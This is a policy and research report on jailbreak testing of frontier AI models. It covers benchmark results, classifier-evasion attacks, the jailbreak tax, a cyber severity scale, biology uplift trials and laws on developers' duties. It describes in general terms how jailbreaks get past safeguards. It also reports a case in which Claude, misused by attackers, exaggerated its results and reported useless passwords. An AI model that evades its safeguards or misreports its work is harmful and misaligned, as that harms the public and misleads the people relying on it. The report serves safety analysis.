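MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test in October 2026 that people may be tempted to apply to closed models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested only eight open-weight systems, so their figures say nothing directly about Claude or GPT. Their method is still useful, because they put each harmful request to a system twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. They call the difference the resilience gap:

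$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe answers without attack}-\text{safe answers under attack}$$

Across all the systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the first measurement, a reader would wrongly attribute the whole 18.65% to the jailbreaks.

The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the overall average implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger systems even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that some systems may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse for that reason, though the systems may also have misunderstood the altered request. A system that has learned to spot well-known attacks would look resilient on this test but might still fail against an unfamiliar one.

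### Why the results seem to conflict

| Tester and date | Models | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Two unnamed systems | 10 minutes; over 7 hours | One method works across a range of biological misuse requests | Broke both |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | One method works on malicious cyber requests | Worked on all of OpenAI's requests |
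| UK AI Security Institute, 2026, before launch | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hours in some rounds | Universal cyber jailbreak | Found in every round |
| Timm and colleagues, June and July 2026 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks | One attack works on at least 75% of requests in a field | 448, 249, none and none |
| GAO, spring 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Under 12 hours each | One feasible attack plan | All four |
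| Franco, 2026 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 15,652 automated attempts each | Four of five judges call one answer harmful | 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19% |
| Maple and colleagues, October 2026 | Eight open-weight systems | 264 requests, 11 known attacks | An answer breaks MLCommons' safety standard | Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% |

In this table, the UK institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol and FAR.AI did not. The institute's experts could study the model and change their approach, while FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks. The institute also attacked versions from before the launch, and OpenAI had dealt with the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI ran its tests. Both results can therefore be right. Together they suggest that Sol resists attacks an amateur could copy from the internet, but not necessarily a professional team with a few days to work on it.

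The two attacks that Franco ran on all three models succeeded 426 times against Fable 5, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each request, and a success on one request didn't have to help with any other. FAR.AI was looking for one attack that would unlock three quarters of a field. A model that wrongly complies with one request in twenty could therefore fail Franco's kind of test hundreds of times without ever failing FAR.AI's.

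GAO used another standard, under which testers needed only one plan and could keep working on the same chatbot until they had it. That may be the right standard for a bombing, since an attacker may need only one workable plan. A biological weapon takes many steps, so a test for universal jailbreaks better reflects what an attacker would need.

### Capability and resistance

The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against each model with that model's score on the GPQA science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

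The institute thinks that money and effort spent on safeguards matter much more than a model's ability. A capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a disguised request that a weaker classifier guarding it can't read. The statistic doesn't prove that effort matters more, and it comes from one contest and one measure of ability. The best models may still often be well defended, since a company that can afford to train one can also afford good classifiers. But the statistic is a good reason not to expect resistance to improve automatically as models do.

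The 2026 tests of successive versions support the same conclusion. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's weaknesses in biology, but FAR.AI found at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in each of the other four fields. Fable 5.1 seems less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5 but better on child safety. A developer can evidently strengthen a model's defenses in one area and weaken them in another in the same release, so a good result for one version is only weak evidence about the next.

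Differences between developers are larger still. The figure for Fable 5, more than $14,200, is over 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5. The Next Web reported that Cisco's attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but that wouldn't explain why some models did so much better than others.

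This spread is encouraging for supporters of layered safeguards, because it shows that investment makes models harder to jailbreak. But it also limits what any one company's investment can achieve. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 will probably try Grok or Gemini next, so everyone's security depends heavily on the most easily jailbroken of the leading models. This argument is convincing for help that all of these models can give, but less so for the rarest abilities, such as Mythos-level hacking, which an attacker can't get by jailbreaking a less capable model.

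Whether resistance is rising fast enough therefore depends on the developer and the subject. Even the weaker developers have improved in biology. In cybersecurity, the UK institute still took only hours to find jailbreaks in its 2026 tests, so OpenAI would have very little time to respond if someone else found the same jailbreak after the launch.

None of the tests in the table covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Gray Swan's November figure of 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon partly fills this gap, but it measures single attempts on biology and doesn't come from a search for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has released two successors to Fable 5 since June, and Franco's results for the first are a good reason not to assume the second is as hard to break as Fable 5.

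## What an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak

Most jailbreak tests end once a model has given a forbidden answer. An attacker still has to use that answer, which may be wrong or no better than what a search engine finds. A bypass that makes a catastrophe more likely may justify taking a model offline, but a patch and an account ban are probably enough if it only produces text the developer didn't want.

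The evidence suggests that jailbreaks help attackers a lot with work they can do at a computer, and that they help more as models improve. There is much less evidence that jailbreaks help beginners with laboratory work, but the best trial used models that are now more than a year old.

### How much quality a jailbreak costs

Many jailbreaks disguise a request, and the model has to work through the disguise before it can think about the question. Researchers measure the resulting loss of quality, the jailbreak tax, by comparing the model's normal score on a test, $A_0$, with its score through the jailbreak, $A_j$:

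$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_0-A_j}{A_0}$$

A model that normally scores 60% but only 40% when jailbroken has lost 20 percentage points, or a third of its score. This loss is called the jailbreak tax. A high tax would be good for developers, because attackers who got past the safeguards would get a much worse model than the one on sale. An early study of eight attacks on older models found taxes from almost nothing to over 90%.

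*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's own models to see whether jailbreaks still make answers worse when the model is stronger. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers used five benchmarks of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, and assumed that jailbreaks would degrade harmful answers just as much. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a careful attacker might.

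When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark score (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Even through a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Stronger models seem to lose less partly because they can understand disguised prompts that weaker models can't.

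The average probably overstates what a skilled attacker would lose. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and an attacker can choose whichever working jailbreak does the least damage to the model's answers. The best one in the study was the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026. It got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three Claude models, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues did not find that attacks tuned to evade classifiers more reliably did more damage to the answers.

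They therefore advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case. A safety case has to cover the best jailbreak an attacker could get, used on the developer's newest model, where the tax is likely to be lowest. A developer can still count a loss it has measured for a particular model, jailbreak and task.

The performance lost to a jailbreak may matter more in long projects than these figures suggest. If a model normally gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A 7.7% loss on each step lowers that to about 16%, and a 2% loss lowers it to about 28%. Attackers who can spot mistakes would do better than this, because they can ask again. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, and the jailbreaks they tried reduced its performance by 40% on average. But the UK institute's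 testers apparently saw no loss when a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol did long cyber tasks. It isn't clear yet which result is typical.

### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

A jailbroken model can do excellent work without giving an attacker anything new. In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 came back online, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which is meant to account for this. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

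| Axis | What raters ask | What scores lowest | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It adds nothing | It gives expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single flaw | It works across many tasks |
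| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to mount a real attack? | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of it? | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is public, or nearly as easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise but not lower. They might raise it for a single very dangerous answer, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

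Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in very widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a capable model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems, so the jailbreak would get a severe rating. If someone did the same thing today, the model would behave the same way, but the attacker would gain no capability because Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak would therefore be rated CJS-0, even if it were public and took no effort to use.

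That method may be wrong for rating the jailbreak, though it is sensible for rating the answer, because a technique that makes a model find Log4Shell today might also make it find a flaw nobody knows about. A rater who tried only known flaws would miss this. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models in June had the same weakness. Raters should have to try a jailbreak on hard targets before scoring its capability gain as zero.

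The moving baseline creates another problem. The draft compares a jailbroken model with other publicly available tools, so a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though the attacker gains the same abilities as before. If five companies all sold models that were easy to jailbreak, each could truthfully say that its own weakness added nothing, although attackers would be much better off than if all five had good safeguards. A moving baseline makes sense when a government is deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can use another. A second score, measured against a fixed baseline such as the tools available at the start of the year, would be better for tracking the total danger.

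It also matters that a developer wrote the draft. Anthropic had just spent weeks arguing that the Amazon bypass was minor because other models could do the same work, and by that reasoning the bypass would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. That doesn't make the principle wrong. Anthropic drew on feedback from the government and partner companies, and the rule against lowering a score limits how far a developer can play down a result. But the scores on the four axes are still judgements, and the developer, who knows the most about a jailbreak, also has the most to lose from a high rating. Someone independent should at least check the capability score.

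The capability gain score affects the total more than simple addition suggests. A public, easy jailbreak with no capability gain scores zero overall, but with even a tiny gain it can also get points on the other three axes. Raters will probably also disagree most about whether a jailbreak provides no gain or a little.

The draft covers only cyberattacks. In biology, the best evidence comes from experiments that give some people AI and others only the internet, because raters can't run a scanner to see what an attacker could have done without AI.

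### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest such experiment, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

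The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what a novice would have gained by getting past the classifiers completely.

The AI group did no better than the internet group on the main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, one of the three tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

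This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, since the pooled estimate makes an effect above 2.6-fold unlikely for the models of that summer. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

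The trial was also easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Even participants who succeeded would still have been far from making a weapon.

A reanalysis published in November casts doubt on a common interpretation of the result, that hands-on skill (often called tacit knowledge) is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find where people in the AI group had gone wrong in a task that involved assembling DNA. The original study had recorded 56 of them as requesting the right materials, and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the bench work had stopped most of them. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used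 those. Only 29 made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

People who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have matched them even with good advice. But much of the failure seems to have come from mistakes in the models' advice, which a better model can avoid. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

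*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result gives this some support, because more than half of the novices in the internet group taught themselves a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

Trials like this are too slow to repeat for every model release. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, and the results came out about six months later.

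### Beginners at a computer

Early trials found that AI helped little with planning attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans.

More recent models do much better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

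The multiplier makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. That is a ratio of about 3.4, so the published multiplier presumably includes a statistical adjustment. Someone who gets five answers in six wrong, and can't tell which, isn't ready to carry out a complicated project. The study's design also had some weaknesses, since ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work and a few of them found some of the questions online.

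In this study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information even though the safeguards were on. None of the models was as tightly guarded as Fable 5. Still, the result suggests that the number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of what attackers can learn, because a lot of useful help may not require a jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar advantage. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, a more worrying result than that of Hong and colleagues because it suggests that models help novices more.

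### People who already have training

A novice has the most to learn from a model, but a trained biologist may be more dangerous because they can spot its mistakes. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, mostly using a version with its safeguards removed, biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. On Anthropic's scale, this means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert in these tests has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

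Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a lot to the designs, but reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to start with overoptimistic plans and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew enough to challenge it usually caught such errors, while others continued to work from them.

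A harmless exercise gives a better idea of how far a model can replace specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The specialists in plant disease did slightly better on average, but the best of the general biologists beat one of the specialists on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they couldn't have done the task without the model. The exercise was small and entirely on paper, but it suggests that a competent scientist can use a model to work well outside their own field.

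Anthropic judges these gains to be serious. In its June system card for Mythos 5, it wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August, it said that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate this, though it may have some reason to justify blocking so many biology requests. If Anthropic is right, a broad biology jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been far more serious than the cyber bypass that took the model offline.

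GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use AI agents to test many more designs than before. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many older benchmark questions no longer distinguish between models, and that models' recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

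### What attackers have actually got

Besides the estimates from trials, developers' threat reports give some idea of what attackers have gained from jailbreaks. Anthropic reported one of the best-documented cases in November 2025. A group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state got past Claude's safeguards and used the model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The company noticed suspicious activity in September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and notified the victims.

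Claude mainly contributed labour. It also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported working passwords that turned out to be useless, so the attackers had to check its output. Experts saw the same weakness in the biology tests, but it hinders a hacker much less, because a false password fails within seconds while a laboratory mistake can take weeks to show up.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a much wider range of misuse. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) highlights one case, a search far too large for people to do by hand. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes spying and work on weapons software, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Other cases include a network of fake dating apps and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

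In its cyber cases, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. It thinks bulk exploit writing by models is a smaller risk than attackers doing every stage of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer people. The November case fits that view well. But these are the company's own estimates, with no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, so they are much less reliable than the trials.

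The report covers only misuse that Anthropic's threat intelligence team noticed and disrupted, and the company chose the most notable and novel cases. Readers therefore can't use it to work out how often attackers succeed or how many go undetected.

It also can't show how much attackers gain from a jailbreak, because some of the misuse, such as programming the fake dating apps, may not have needed one.

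Most of the public cases so far involve people doing familiar kinds of harm with less effort. These cases don't show that a jailbreak of the newest models would be equally limited, because almost none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. There is the least public evidence about misuse of the abilities that worry governments most.

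## What the law can require of a developer

No law in the United States or the European Union forbids a company to sell a model simply because people can jailbreak it. The EU comes closest: it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, and its code of practice mentions jailbreaking by name. American developers mostly have to publish a safety plan and follow it, although the government showed in June 2026 that it could use export law to take a model off the market.

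These rules differ in what developers must prove. A company might have to show, for example, that its model lacks an ability, or only that it told the truth about its safeguards. Whether a new jailbreak puts the company in breach depends largely on what it has to prove.

### Ruling out a hazardous capability

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, came closest to regulating what a model could do with its safeguards removed. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or expected to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. *Q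 and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an explainer from that spring, put the threshold for a hazardous capability at roughly $500 million of damage, or a threat of similar gravity.

A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. To make it, the developer had to leave a safety margin and, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, allow for changes that someone might make to the model after training. Refusals that a customer could remove by fine-tuning would therefore have done little to support the determination.

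The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024). It had a point about timing, because the developer had to rule out an ability in a model that didn't exist yet. Tests on smaller models give some idea of what a larger one will do, but new abilities have often surprised developers.

Legislators changed the clause several times. They first renamed it a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could choose to claim, and the Senate passed that version on 21 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A later text on LegiPlex instead required "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Then the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption,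 among amendments meant to "clarify and strengthen" the bill.

Removing the exemption made the law stricter in one way, because a developer could no longer skip the safeguards by judging its own model harmless. If that judgment had been wrong, the public would have been exposed to a harmful model without safeguards. But the change also took away an easier way to comply for developers well behind the leaders, whose models probably were harmless.

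The remaining duty was to manage risk. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July version of the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August the legislature softened this again, to "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how risky their uses were. The capability exemption had already been removed, so we can infer little from the veto about whether he would have accepted it.

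### Safeguards that are good enough

The EU's AI Act regulates what developers do about the dangers their models may pose. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and carry out adversarial testing, which includes trying to jailbreak the model. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

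The Act doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work, but companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. Companies that sign also agree to take account of how they release the model, so safeguards that are sufficient for a closed service may not be sufficient for open weights.

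The developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model against them and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The chapter generally expects outside evaluators to take part, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators. The AI Office can then question the report or run its own evaluation of the model. A court would make the final decision, but none has yet interpreted "sufficiently robust".

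Signing the code is voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the code doesn't bind companies or courts, but that the Commission has said its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. All four developers in FAR.AI's summer 2026 tests have therefore promised the Commission robust safeguards, although two of their models were easy to break. A safeguard that publicly known tricks can defeat hardly seems "sufficiently robust" for a model that could help cause mass harm. But Google or xAI might answer that its model couldn't give that much help, in which case weaker safeguards might be sufficient. FAR.AI's results alone don't establish whether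 either company's model could.

### Publishing a plan and following it

California replaced SB 1047 with a much lighter law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

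SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. A company that promised to fix every universal jailbreak within two days could face a penalty for taking a week, while one that promised only to review jailbreaks "as appropriate" could take months and probably comply. The law doesn't treat a jailbreak as a critical safety incident unless serious harm follows from it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought most of the Act into line with California's SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than SB 53's, and set up an office to oversee developers. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

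Developers find rules of this kind easy to accept because most of the leading ones already published such frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests. That detail would help a lot with jailbreaks, because a developer could say it "red-teamed the safeguards" after an afternoon of testing or after thousands of hours.

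### Stopping a release

The Commerce Department used export law to issue the order against Fable 5, without stating a standard for jailbreaks or holding a hearing first. It still has the powers it used.

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary process in which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

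That clause limits only what officials can do under that section, not the powers the government has under other laws. This is why the June order could follow so soon without formally contradicting it. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, a small step towards targeting misuse.

By September, the White House had given a handful of technology companies high-level details of how the voluntary process works but had published no specifics, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records.

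U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in July 2026. According to LawAI, Trahan had written that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities persuaded her to support the bill's predecessor. The bill would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh.

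A universal jailbreak is not a "critical safety incident" under the bill or California law, but the government could still learn of one quickly. If new information convinces the verifier that its last favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that to the developer and the department within seven days. If the verifier thinks the failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, or restrict who may use it and for what.

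The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than ordinary speech does, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A Secretary could argue that a model on sale with a serious open jailbreak already presents such a risk, even if no attack is under way.

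The bill would also weaken an argument that Anthropic made in June. Information from a model is excluded from catastrophic risk only if people can find something similar "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse a leak of information by showing that a rival's chatbot leaks it too. The bill is less clear about exploit code, because another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and help from an open-weight model arguably is publicly available.

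The bill would require a final suspension order to give the factual basis for the finding. Every order would have to state what would end it and describe any fix that could make the model acceptable. Anthropic got none of that in writing on 12 June, as far as the public accounts show. However, the bill would let the Secretary act without asking a court first.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets the developer, which profits from releasing a model, decide first whether a dangerous one should be released. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that the department could raise but not lower the computing threshold for a covered model. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power might fall outside the law.

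The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by then. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make it much harder to suspend a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge.

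Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. But the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted. Evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

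The events of June show the advantages of a court hearing. The department would probably have lost on the public evidence, because Amazon's researchers had shown only what the bypass did with known or planted flaws. It would have had to produce whatever its own tests had found. But a jailbreak can spread online in hours, faster than a court is likely to rule, and a department that needs proof of imminent catastrophe may have to wait until very late to go to court.

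The draft, which has no legal force, is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had said a few months earlier. In its June proposals, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic (2026) argued that federal law should override state law only narrowly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later called the draft's wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

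### Telling the truth about safeguards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on false claims without a new AI law, because it already has the power to pursue "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had opened an inquiry that summer into possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The agency has announced no findings.

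A jailbreak alone doesn't make a company's claims deceptive. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that people would find jailbreaks, so a customer would have little basis for claiming to have been told otherwise. More specific claims carry more risk. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 provides "no such unique offensive capabilities" may be true of the service but not of the model behind it, so the FTC would have to determine which one an ordinary customer would think the statement describes.

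Enforcement against false claims also gives developers a reason not to publish red-team results, because a developer that publishes nothing has made no claim for the FTC to check. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring disclosure and banning "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban for its model reports, but it covers only inaccuracies that the developer knew about.

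The table shows the status of each measure and what would follow if someone found a universal jailbreak tomorrow that had not yet caused harm.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What a new universal jailbreak would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Commission can enforce the Act | Signatories must revise their risk report if the jailbreak seriously undermines it |
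| SB 53 (California) | In force | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Export controls | Available; the Fable 5 order ended on 30 June | A licence requirement, if the Commerce Department wants one |
| June executive order | In effect, voluntary for developers | Nothing automatic |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | A report within seven days if the verifier withdraws its approval, and possibly suspension |
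| Anthropic's draft | Not law | Possibly a petition to a federal court |
| FTC inquiry | Open | Action only if the company misled customers or treated them unfairly |

### Four rules applied to four models

The practical differences are easier to see with the four models that FAR.AI tested in June and July 2026. Suppose a regulator had applied one of four simplified rules to them at the end of July:

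- The model, with its safeguards removed, must have no hazardous capability.
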